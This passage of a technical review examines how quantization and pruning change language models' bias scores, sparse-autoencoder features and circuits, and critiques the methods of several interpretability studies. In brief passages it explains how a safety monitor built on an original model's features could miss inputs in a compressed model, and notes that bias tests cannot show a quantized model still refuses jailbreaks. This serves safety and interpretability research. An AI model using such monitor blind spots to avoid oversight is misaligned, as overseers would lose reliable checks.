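About 2% of overall bias scores changed significantly with eight-bit weights, compared with 9–13% with the four-bit methods. Scores rose about as often as they fell. Larger models were not consistently more stable, although Dutta and colleagues had found that larger models usually flip less.

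The most extreme changes for individual groups were a 14.1% fall in biased responses about short people and an 18.6% rise in those about men. The paper says both changes occurred within one model, but its detailed results show the fall in a 14B model and the rise in a 0.5B model. Across the quantized versions of the 14B model, the changes were −10.3% for short people and +7% for men. Averaged over all models, they were −1.1% and +1.6%. The largest changes among so many comparisons will be large partly by chance, so these figures support testing each group more than they predict which groups will be affected.

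On one of the bias tests, the safe response was to say that the question couldn't be answered. The models chose it with near certainty, and quantization changed fewer than 1% of their responses. This suggests that quantization is less likely to change a safe response if the original model is confident in it. But refusing a dangerous request is a different behaviour, and a jailbreak is designed to make the decision a close one, so tests of bias can't establish that a quantized model will still refuse.

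### Changes that the answers don't reveal

Quantization can change a model's scores without changing its answers. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. Four-bit quantization flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers and barely affected accuracy. However, the scores behind the answers could move towards those the model gives when uninformative average values replace the picture. A correct answer whose score was far from the threshold stays correct after such a shift, but a smaller further shift would then make it wrong.

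A compressed model could match the original's scores and still compute its answers differently. If absorption occurred during compression, so that the "animal" feature no longer activated on dogs, both models could answer every question about dogs correctly, but a safety monitor that uses the original's "animal" feature would miss dogs in the compressed model.

Testing more questions reduces this uncertainty only for inputs like those in the test. If two models agree on 3,000 randomly chosen questions, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in 1,000 questions of the same kind. This bound doesn't apply to unusual inputs or to the features behind the answers. To check the features, researchers have to compare activations directly. Duan did this and found damaged features in a model whose perplexity had improved.

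## Internal features of pruned and quantized models

Researchers test whether compression changed a model's features by running the original and compressed models on the same text and comparing their activations through sparse autoencoders. They can use one autoencoder for both models or train one for each, and the two designs are prone to different errors.

### One autoencoder or two

In the first design, the researchers use an autoencoder trained on the original model, without retraining it, to encode both models' activations on the same tokens. They then check whether each latent still fires in the same places. Since only the model's weights differ, training noise in the autoencoder can't explain a change. But researchers using this test can mistake a shifted feature for a lost one. If compression rotates the model's "dog" direction by 30 degrees, the autoencoder's dog latent will respond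 less reliably to dogs, even if the model still represents them well. The autoencoder also has no latent for a feature that exists only in the compressed model.

In the second design, the researchers train a new autoencoder on each model and match the decoder directions. The new dictionary can capture features whose directions have changed. But even two autoencoders trained on the same model differ, so a missing match may come from autoencoder training rather than compression. Matching directions also doesn't measure when the latents fire.

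A third option is a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models at once. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) describes it as the right tool for studying what a particular change did to a model, but it requires new training for every pair of models.

### Feature survival after rounding

Duan used a fixed autoencoder to study Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B after rounding their weights to between eight and four bits. For latent $j$, let $x_t$ be its strength at token $t$ in the original model and $y_t$ its strength in the rounded one. Where independence scores correlate two latents of one model, the survival score correlates one latent with itself across two models, dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations:

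$$c_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{sd}(x)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}$$

A latent survives if its score is above 0.9, is degraded if between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged if below 0.5. Duan counted only active latents, meaning those that fire on more than one token in a thousand in the original model.

If a latent fires on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, a score of 0.9 means that about a tenth of its firings have moved to other tokens. The score can't detect a uniform weakening, because halving the strength of every firing would leave the score at 1.

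| Bits | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At seven bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its active latents degraded. At six bits, only about half of the active latents survived, but none was damaged, so rounding had blurred them without destroying them. When Duan measured perplexity with more preceding text for each token, the six-bit model was 3.5% better than the original.

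The improvement at seven bits appeared in all five random samples of the text, so it is reproducible. But the original Gemma had a perplexity of 458 by the first method and 46 by the second, both strangely high for a model of its size. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, measured a similar 410 and suggested that short passages were part of the cause. Yet in the same study the smaller Llama 3.2 1B had a perplexity of 17.7, so something else was probably wrong with the Gemma evaluations. When a model predicts text this badly, a 6% improvement is weak evidence about normal use. Duan recorded the latents with the same set-up that gave 458, so the survival rates could be affected too.

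Pythia's baseline perplexity of 68 is more believable for such a small model. Perplexity rose at every step, but by only 2.3% at seven bits, where 13.7% of active latents degraded. This supports the more modest claim that a small change in perplexity can accompany a larger change in features.

The survival rate depends heavily on the cutoff, which Duan chose. Gemma's median score at six bits was 0.903, so a cutoff of 0.9 splits the latents almost in half, and moving it slightly would noticeably change the rate. For Pythia at six bits, 80% of latents survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95.

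The choice of layer affects survival even more. The 62% comes from layer 4 of the six-bit Pythia model, while 99.95% of latents survived at layer 2 of the same model. Duan takes the second layer as a sign that the pattern is general, and survival did fall with fewer bits at both layers. But with a gap this large, a survival rate describes only the layer and autoencoder it was measured on.

Duan tested only round-to-nearest quantization. GPTQ and AWQ would probably preserve more latents at the same number of bits. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found less cause for concern about quantization in general. It reported no major change in the number of dead neurons, which stay inactive, and no major effect that should discourage deployment. These findings are compatible with Duan's, because a unit can fire at the wrong times without being dead.

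### Why weak latents fail first

Duan predicted which latents would survive at six bits using a simple classifier based on four statistics from the original model: how rarely a latent fires, its average strength, its peak strength, and the ratio of peak to average. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. Peak strength was the best single predictor. In Gemma, 5% of the latents in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

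Much of this follows from how the score works. Suppose rounding adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to a latent whose own variance is $v$. The correlation is then

$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 / v}}$$

which is above 0.9 only if the noise variance is less than about 23% of the latent's own. The same noise can therefore leave a strong latent above the cutoff and push a weak one below it. Real latents also have firing thresholds, which this calculation ignores, but it agrees with Duan's explanation that features fail when the disturbance is large relative to their signal.

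It may also explain why pruning and rounding affect nearly the same latents. Duan used magnitude pruning to remove 16–18% of the weights, chosen to give roughly the same perplexity as six-bit rounding. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of latents that failed to survive each method, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma, while unrelated sets of the same sizes would give about 0.24 and 0.37. For Gemma, 0.79 is the highest possible overlap, because 61.4% of the latents failed after pruning and only 48.7% failed after rounding. Nearly every latent that failed after rounding therefore also failed after pruning.

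Duan concludes that some features are vulnerable to compression in general, but they may be vulnerable to any disturbance. This could be tested by adding random noise to the weights, equal in size to the changes compression makes. If the same latents failed, the overlap would be little evidence about compression itself.

### Separate dictionaries for pruned models

Borobia and colleagues used the second design. They trained TopK autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning, with three to five random seeds for each version. Two latents matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They counted a feature as surviving if its latent in the original model's dictionary had a match in the pruned model's.

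| Model and share of weights removed | Original perplexity | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda | Survived, magnitude | Survived, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 64 | 333 | 822 | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 489 | 21% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 18 | 2,583 | 53 | 51% | 71% |

More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning in all three models. The paper states that Wanda also consistently had better perplexity, but in its own figures for Gemma 3, magnitude pruning had better perplexity at 20%, 30% and 40% pruning. At those levels, perplexity and feature survival rank the two methods in opposite orders.

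The main finding is that rare features survive better than frequent ones. Borobia and colleagues sorted the original latents into five groups by how often they fire. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. The researchers suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many features share, while rare ones depend on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disturb.

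### The problem of a shared starting point

Borobia and colleagues found that 50–80% of latents matched between the original and pruned models at low levels of pruning, but only 1.1–3.9% matched between dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. They treat the lower figure as the level expected from training noise and conclude that the higher one reflects real features. Paulo and Belrose, using a different matching rule, found that 30–42% of latents matched across seeds.

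However, if dictionaries with different starting weights share less than 4% of their latents on an unchanged model, pruning can't raise that share to 80%. The dictionaries for the original and pruned models must have had the same starting weights, which is consistent with the paper's use of seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. Some latents may then match because neither latent in the pair moved far from its starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that ordinary training leaves many decoder directions close to where they began. A fairer baseline would be two dictionaries trained on the original model from the same starting weights but with different text, which would probably share much more than 4% of their latents.

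The shared start could also make rare features look more robust than they are. A latent's direction changes mainly when the latent fires, so a rare latent tends to stay closer to its starting point. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Duan also found that frequently firing latents were more likely to fail when using a fixed autoencoder, which has no second training run. But the shared start makes the size of the difference between rare and frequent features hard to trust.

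Llama's result with magnitude pruning is another reason for caution. Pruning raised the model's perplexity from 18 to 2,583, making the model useless, yet half of its latents still had a match.

### Whether surviving features matter more

Borobia and colleagues concluded that whether a feature survives pruning does not predict its causal importance. They took the 100 latents with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, and switched them off one at a time. They then measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 for the best-matched latents and 0.696 for the worst. Across six comparisons, the two groups never differed by more than 1.2%.

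The experiment can't support that conclusion. When the researchers switched off a latent, they also replaced the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then compared the result with the untouched model. Gemma 3's autoencoders left about 37% of the variance unexplained, so this replacement alone would change the predictions considerably, and by the same amount whichever latent was switched off. Each autoencoder had 9,216 latents with 64 active at a time, so an average latent fires on fewer than two tokens in a 256-token prompt. Nearly all of the 0.695 is therefore probably reconstruction error. A better test would compare the full reconstruction with the same reconstruction minus one latent.

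This null result is therefore little reason to reject survival as a measure, but it is no evidence for it either. If a better test gave the same result, the share of surviving features would be a poor guide to how well a compressed model works, because losing an unimportant latent would count as much as losing an essential one. An auditor whose safety monitor relies on a particular latent would still need to know whether that latent fires on the same inputs. The latent's own score is more useful for this than the dictionary average, though it does not measure the latent's effect on the output.

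### Reusing the original autoencoder

Training a new autoencoder for every compressed model takes a lot of compute, so several studies tested whether the original model's autoencoder still works. Borobia and colleagues applied a published autoencoder to Gemma 3 after pruning half of its weights with Wanda. The unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, so they concluded that existing autoencoders remain usable at this level of pruning. But the pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, which means it no longer worked as a language model even though the autoencoder reconstructed its activations accurately.

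New autoencoders had the same problem. As Wanda removed up to 60% of Gemma 3's weights, the share of variance they left unexplained fell from 36.7% to 24.1%, while the model's perplexity rose above 110,000. The activations evidently became easier to reconstruct as the model broke down.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tested two autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B after Wanda had removed half of the model's weights. The old autoencoder was trained before pruning and the new one after. In the residual stream, the new one explained slightly more variance (88.3% against 86.7%). On the RAVEL editing test, the new one was better at changing a city's country (0.64 against 0.58), and the old one was better at changing a Nobel laureate's country of birth (0.79 against 0.63). The old autoencoder was therefore about as good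 as the new one. That could mean that the features survived pruning, or that the new autoencoder wasn't trained as well.

In the 2026 study, Gupte and colleagues kept the old autoencoders and tested them at every layer of the same model. They also added SparseGPT, a pruning method that adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. With half of the weights removed, the averages over all layers were:

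| Version | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.986 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.984 | 0.863 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.847 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

Magnitude pruning lowered the loss recovered score by only 2%, but it lowered targeted probe perturbation by 71% and spurious correlation removal by 36%. Chanin found these last two scores unreliable for ranking working autoencoders but good at detecting broken ones, so the large falls are more meaningful than the small gap between Wanda and SparseGPT. The autoencoder may only be partly responsible for the falls, because even with Wanda the pruned model had a perplexity of 212, and no autoencoder can isolate a concept that the model no longer represents well.

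The study explains the advantage of Wanda and SparseGPT with a quantity called perturbation energy, the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights, $x$ is the layer's input, and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ describes how large the inputs are and how they vary together. Magnitude pruning ignores $\Sigma$. Wanda uses the size of each input but not how inputs vary together. Suppose two inputs are always equal, with an average square of 1, and their weights are 0.3 and −0.3. Their contributions cancel, so removing both weights changes nothing and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0, but Wanda's approximation gives 0.18. SparseGPT uses the full matrix, so it approximates $\varepsilon^2$ most closely.

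This theory correctly predicts that magnitude pruning does the most harm. It also predicts that SparseGPT does the least, but the old autoencoders explained more variance after Wanda than after SparseGPT. Its proof assumes that a small change in an activation causes at most a proportionally small change in the reconstruction. The JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma violate that assumption, because a tiny change can make a latent just above its threshold drop to zero.

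The researchers also report that, averaged over all methods and scores, the middle layers are the most fragile. They suggest that these layers inherit errors from earlier ones. However, magnitude pruning reduced explained variance slightly more in the late layers.

### Perplexity and damage to a known circuit

Researchers can also check what pruning does to a mechanism they already understand, such as the one GPT-2 Small uses to finish the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary" and not the repeated name "John". Earlier work traced it to 26 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed whole attention heads or whole MLP neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights or at random. They tested each version on 300 sentences of this kind and measured perplexity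 on children's stories:

| Version | Perplexity | Right name preferred | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 | 94.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.1 | 36.4% | 0.880 | 0.801 |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 74.6 | 17.7% | 0.856 | 0.698 |
| 50% of heads, by size | 41.2 | 45.7% | 0.977 | 0.917 |

The model with missing neurons had better perplexity than the one with heads missing at random, but it chose the wrong name far more often. It did worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time. All 26 heads were still present, but those that normally copy the right name now copied the other one. One of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one. An audit that only checked whether the circuit's parts were present would have missed this failure.

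The last two columns compare the pruned model's activations with the original's. Cosine similarity is the average cosine of the angle between the two models' activations for the same input. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the models' activations, with one row per input and the column averages subtracted, its linear version is

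$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

CKA is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. Such a rotation could ruin every latent of a fixed autoencoder, so a high CKA does not show that the autoencoder still works.

Both measures correctly rank the model with missing neurons as more changed than the one with heads missing at random. But they are highest for the model with half of its heads removed by size, which had lost the circuit's output heads and had accuracy close to chance. An average over the whole activation can miss the loss of a small circuit. The error of a fixed autoencoder was no more reliable. For the model with missing neurons, it was about 350 times the original model's error at layer 1 but slightly lower than the original's at layer 6.

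These models were so badly damaged that a perplexity check would have ruled them all out. Even the best in the table had a perplexity more than three times worse than the original's. The study therefore shows that perplexity can misrank damaged models, but not that a model with a reversed circuit would pass a perplexity check. The paper describes the fault as invisible to accuracy, but testing the task directly also exposes it. The cause is less certain, because the explanation depends on the researchers having removed the neurons with the largest weights, while according to the methods section they removed those with the smallest.

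Different tasks depend on different parts of the model. A second circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, relies mostly on MLP layers. Removing 30% of neurons by size left 0.2% of answers correct, compared with 66.1% after removing 30% of heads by size.

Even a test of the right task can understate damage to a circuit, because other parts of the model may compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on similar sentences. They took the ten heads in Pythia-410M that contribute most to the right name and rounded them to four bits, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution to the right name's lead fell by 1.70 logits, the units of the model's raw scores, but the lead fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model made up for about two thirds of the loss.

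Some of this compensation comes from heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to predict. When the signal for that name weakens, these heads suppress it less. An experiment that switches off a component and records only the output can therefore underestimate the component's importance.

Larger models compensated much less. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits, the lead didn't fall in the 410-million-parameter model, but it fell by 0.38 in a 12-billion-parameter model. A compression setting that appears harmless in a small model may therefore visibly damage a large one, even if the circuit loses the same amount.

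## Whether small circuits in sparse models are faithful

Researchers could see what pruning did to GPT-2's name circuit because earlier work had already mapped that circuit. For most tasks, no one has mapped the circuit, so an automatic search has to find it. A circuit that can do a task on its own may do it differently from the whole model, in which case it does not explain how the model does the task. Faithfulness matters most for weight-sparse models, because small, readable circuits are the main reason to use these models despite their drawbacks.

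### How the search works

In OpenAI's weight-sparse study, Gao and colleagues started each training run with dense weights and zeroed more and more of them over the first half. They then wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

A node in their circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and replaced its activation $x_i$ with

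$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. The search adjusts the $\tau_i$ to reduce the loss on the task plus a penalty for each node it keeps. The weights themselves stay fixed. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

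The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is measured in edges and averaged over the tasks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, although Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

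### Evidence for the published circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits were necessary. They fixed the circuit's nodes at their average values, left the rest of the model unchanged, and found that performance on the tasks collapsed. The model therefore depends on those nodes, though it could use them differently than the isolated circuit does.

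A correct prediction about the full model is stronger evidence. The circuit for nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A wrong account of the mechanism probably would not predict such a specific error. However, the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, each taking about a day, and chose ones that seemed simple.

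They also acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing says a node outside the circuit should be replaceable by any value it takes on ordinary text, not only by its average. This requirement alone was much harder to satisfy in early tests.

### Four warnings from a replication

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, reported a replication that used models trained on simple English stories and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only some did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four problems when comparing them with the full models.

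The first used a nonsense version of a task in which the model continues a sentence such as "when Leo ran," with "he" or "she". The right answer became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task took only about 10 nodes at a similar loss, but for an unfamiliar task nobody would know what size to expect. Choosing which nodes to remove can evidently create a new ability, much as training does. Earlier studies had found that similar masks work on vision networks with random weights.

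A circuit for the real pronoun task lacked an important attention pattern. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the prompt back to the name, but in the circuit the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept only channels that respond strongly to names, so the other tokens contributed almost nothing.

Some nodes also had a different meaning in the circuit than in the full model. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. A label based on how such a node behaves in the circuit would be wrong for the full model.

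Some circuits generalised differently from the full model. Drori used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Every prompt in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule. Of 100 searches, 77 found circuits that reached the target loss, but many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

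These results don't show that the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros because that gave smaller circuits, and later thought that using averages might have made the circuits more faithful, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The replication does show that a circuit can be small, accurate and easy to interpret while misrepresenting the model. Drori's criticism is about how the circuits were found, and it leaves open whether sparse training simplifies a model's computation. To find out, researchers would have to compare sparse and dense models again with a search that finds faithful circuits.

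### Why removing everything else can mislead

Part of the problem comes from layer normalization, which divides an activation by its overall size before the next computation. Suppose ten nodes each contribute 1 towards the right answer and the activation has size 20. After normalization, they contribute 10/20, or 0.5, in total. If the search keeps only one of the ten and removes enough other nodes to reduce the size to 2, that node contributes 1/2, also 0.5, so it appears to contribute as much as all ten did.

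To test whether normalization causes circuits to generalise poorly, Drori recorded the full model's normalization factors and used them in the circuits. The circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. On same-gender prompts, the change made circuits from a larger model generalise better but those from a smaller model generalise worse, so normalization can't be the only cause.

The effects of removed nodes can also cancel out. Suppose a node in the circuit adds 1 to the right answer's score, while two nodes outside it add 5 and subtract 5. Removing both outside nodes leaves the score at 1, so the circuit seems complete. Removing only the node that adds 5 lowers the score to −4, which shows that the circuit omits nodes that affect the answer.

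Researchers who decompose models' weights recommend testing a circuit by removing random subsets of the nodes outside it, or by searching for the subset whose removal does the most damage. A faithful circuit should still work after most of these removals. An unrestricted search could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting small accidental effects on a single input, so the researchers require the search to use one subset for a whole batch of inputs.

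### Circuits in pruned image classifiers

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) takes several of these problems into account in a study of ordinary pruning. Its method, IMPACT, compares dense and pruned vision transformers at five levels: weights, neurons, sparse autoencoder latents, the circuit for each image class, and maps of the pixels that drive a prediction. Zhang used two models, DeiT-III and DeiT-B, and the figures below are for DeiT-III unless stated otherwise.

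Pruned models usually need further training to recover their accuracy, and that training changes a model even if no weights are removed. Zhang therefore gave a copy of the dense model the same extra training without pruning it. A score for how well neurons distinguish one class from the others was 0.853 in the original model, 0.791 in a model with 70% of its weights removed, and 0.773 in the retrained dense model. Extra training therefore caused the fall, and pruning partly reversed it. Without the retrained dense model, the fall would have looked like damage from pruning. In 10 of 14 comparisons of neurons, latents and pixel maps, extra training had at least as large an effect as removing 70% of the weights.

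Zhang's circuits consist of nodes that reproduce the model's decision about one class, such as whether an image shows an alligator. The search followed that of Gao and colleagues with three changes. It had to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. Normalization could not amplify the remaining nodes beyond the full model's level. And Zhang compared circuits only after trimming them to reproduce their models equally well, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

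$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the circuit and the model agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If both predict "alligator" on half of the images, 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If both predict it on only a tenth, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 90% gives a kappa of 0.44. This correction matters because heavily pruned models rarely predict some classes.

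For models pruned with Wanda and retrained on labels, the averages were:

| | Original | 70% of weights removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity of weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit's share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The modularity score measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into strongly connected groups than they would if shuffled. The score rose sharply, but most of the increase came from the pattern of removed weights. When the shuffling left the zeros in place, the 70% model scored only 0.33.

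Pruning removed weights throughout the model, which left the circuits with about three and nine times fewer weights than the dense circuits, but they did not otherwise get smaller. The same caveat applies to the 16-fold result of Gao and colleagues, which counts edges, because a sparse model has fewer edges per node by construction. Drori's node counts suggest that sparse training can also reduce the number of nodes, at least on some tasks. Zhang's explanation is that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that is already organised. Training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start would test this explanation.

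Pruning may make circuits slightly larger, but this is less certain. Extra training alone added 0.24 percentage points to circuit size, and pruning 70% of the weights added another 0.58. But pruned models are more fragile when any nodes are fixed at their averages, which could force the search to keep more nodes. When Zhang instead replaced removed nodes with their activations on other images, the circuits of one model with 70% of its weights pruned were still larger than the original's, but those of a model with 90% pruned were not measurably different. No setting showed a statistically clear reduction in circuit size.

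Small choices in the search greatly affected the results. For one 90% model, the circuits appeared 6.1 points larger than the original model's when the search processed all images of the class first, but 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled. A search based on labels could also find circuits for a rule that the model doesn't follow. When Zhang searched for circuits that assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, the resulting circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19% of the nodes. Drori's nonsense task showed the same fault. Even the improved search leaves circuits of about 11,000 nodes, or 15% of the total, which few people could read.

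### Testing a circuit by repairing the model

Pruning harms some classes much more than others, which gave Zhang another way to test the circuits. If a circuit contains what the model needs to recognise a class, restoring the circuit's weights should repair most of the damage to that class.

Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, then restored some of those within the class's original circuit, about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers. For alligators, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after the repair. Across 100 classes, the repair reversed 93% of the total drop in the right class's log-probability for Wanda and 81% for magnitude pruning. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes reversed at most 42%, as did restoring a similar number of weights with matching pruning scores from outside the circuit.

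Circuits were also more useful than simpler ways of choosing weights. Choosing weights by the best measure of their importance to a class undid about 65% of the damage.

This test keeps the rest of the pruned model running, so a circuit can't succeed merely because the search removed everything that interfered with it, as can happen when circuits are judged in isolation. The result is good evidence that the circuits contain weights that each class depends on. It doesn't show that the isolated circuit reaches its decision in the same way as the model, and Zhang tested only circuits from the dense models.

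### Making sparse units from a dense model

Pruning keeps a model's original units, but researchers can also rewrite the weights in terms of new ones. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form one new unit, which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Fitting these units doesn't require training a separate replacement network.

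The researchers compared the method with alternatives such as transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP block from its input using a few active latents. They compared circuits only if the two replacements had nearly the same loss before any units were removed. On models from GPT-2 to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, circuits made of the new units generally needed fewer edges to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. Factorisations with dense matrices did not give the same advantage, so the sparse connections contribute to it.

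Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect on the task instead of training a mask, so the search has less freedom to assemble a new solution. However, Gao and colleagues showed that learned masks find much smaller circuits. The main tests also fix every unit outside the circuit at its average, so the effects of removed units could still cancel each other.

### Explaining one weight at a time

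Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero at a time instead of searching for circuits. They left the rest of the model intact, so other parts could not take on new roles.

For each weight, a language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify the tokens where removing that weight changed the studied model's predictions most. For example, one function checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

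To score a function $f$, let $L_0$ be the original loss and $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight. Let $L_f$ be the loss when the weight works only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it works only where $f$ is false. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

and the score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the weight works only where $f$ is true, the rise is 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. If it works only elsewhere, the rise is 0.0008, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A function that is true for more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

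The share of nonzero weights that passed depended heavily on the text used for the test:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column requires a high average over ten samples and enough consistency to rule out luck. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version of the study, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These figures match the single-sample test, so they are too optimistic.

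Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The share of weights that are interpretable is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. One reason is that the sparse model's individual weights tend to have larger effects, whereas many effects in dense models are too small to measure reliably. But even among weights with effects of similar size, a larger share was interpretable in sparse models.

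Most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still lack a reliable description. Some may have a clear role that a short function can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. They add that most parameters are interpretable if the zeros are counted, but this follows from the model's design, which sets about 99% of the weights to zero.

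### Large weights that do nothing useful

Reading weights directly is harder in ordinary models because superposition creates connections that training did not select for. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studied these interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The study used a transcoder for the MLP block and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and latent on the others and on the output. This produced about 331 million "virtual" weights, because connections that share the same few dimensions in the model appear separately.

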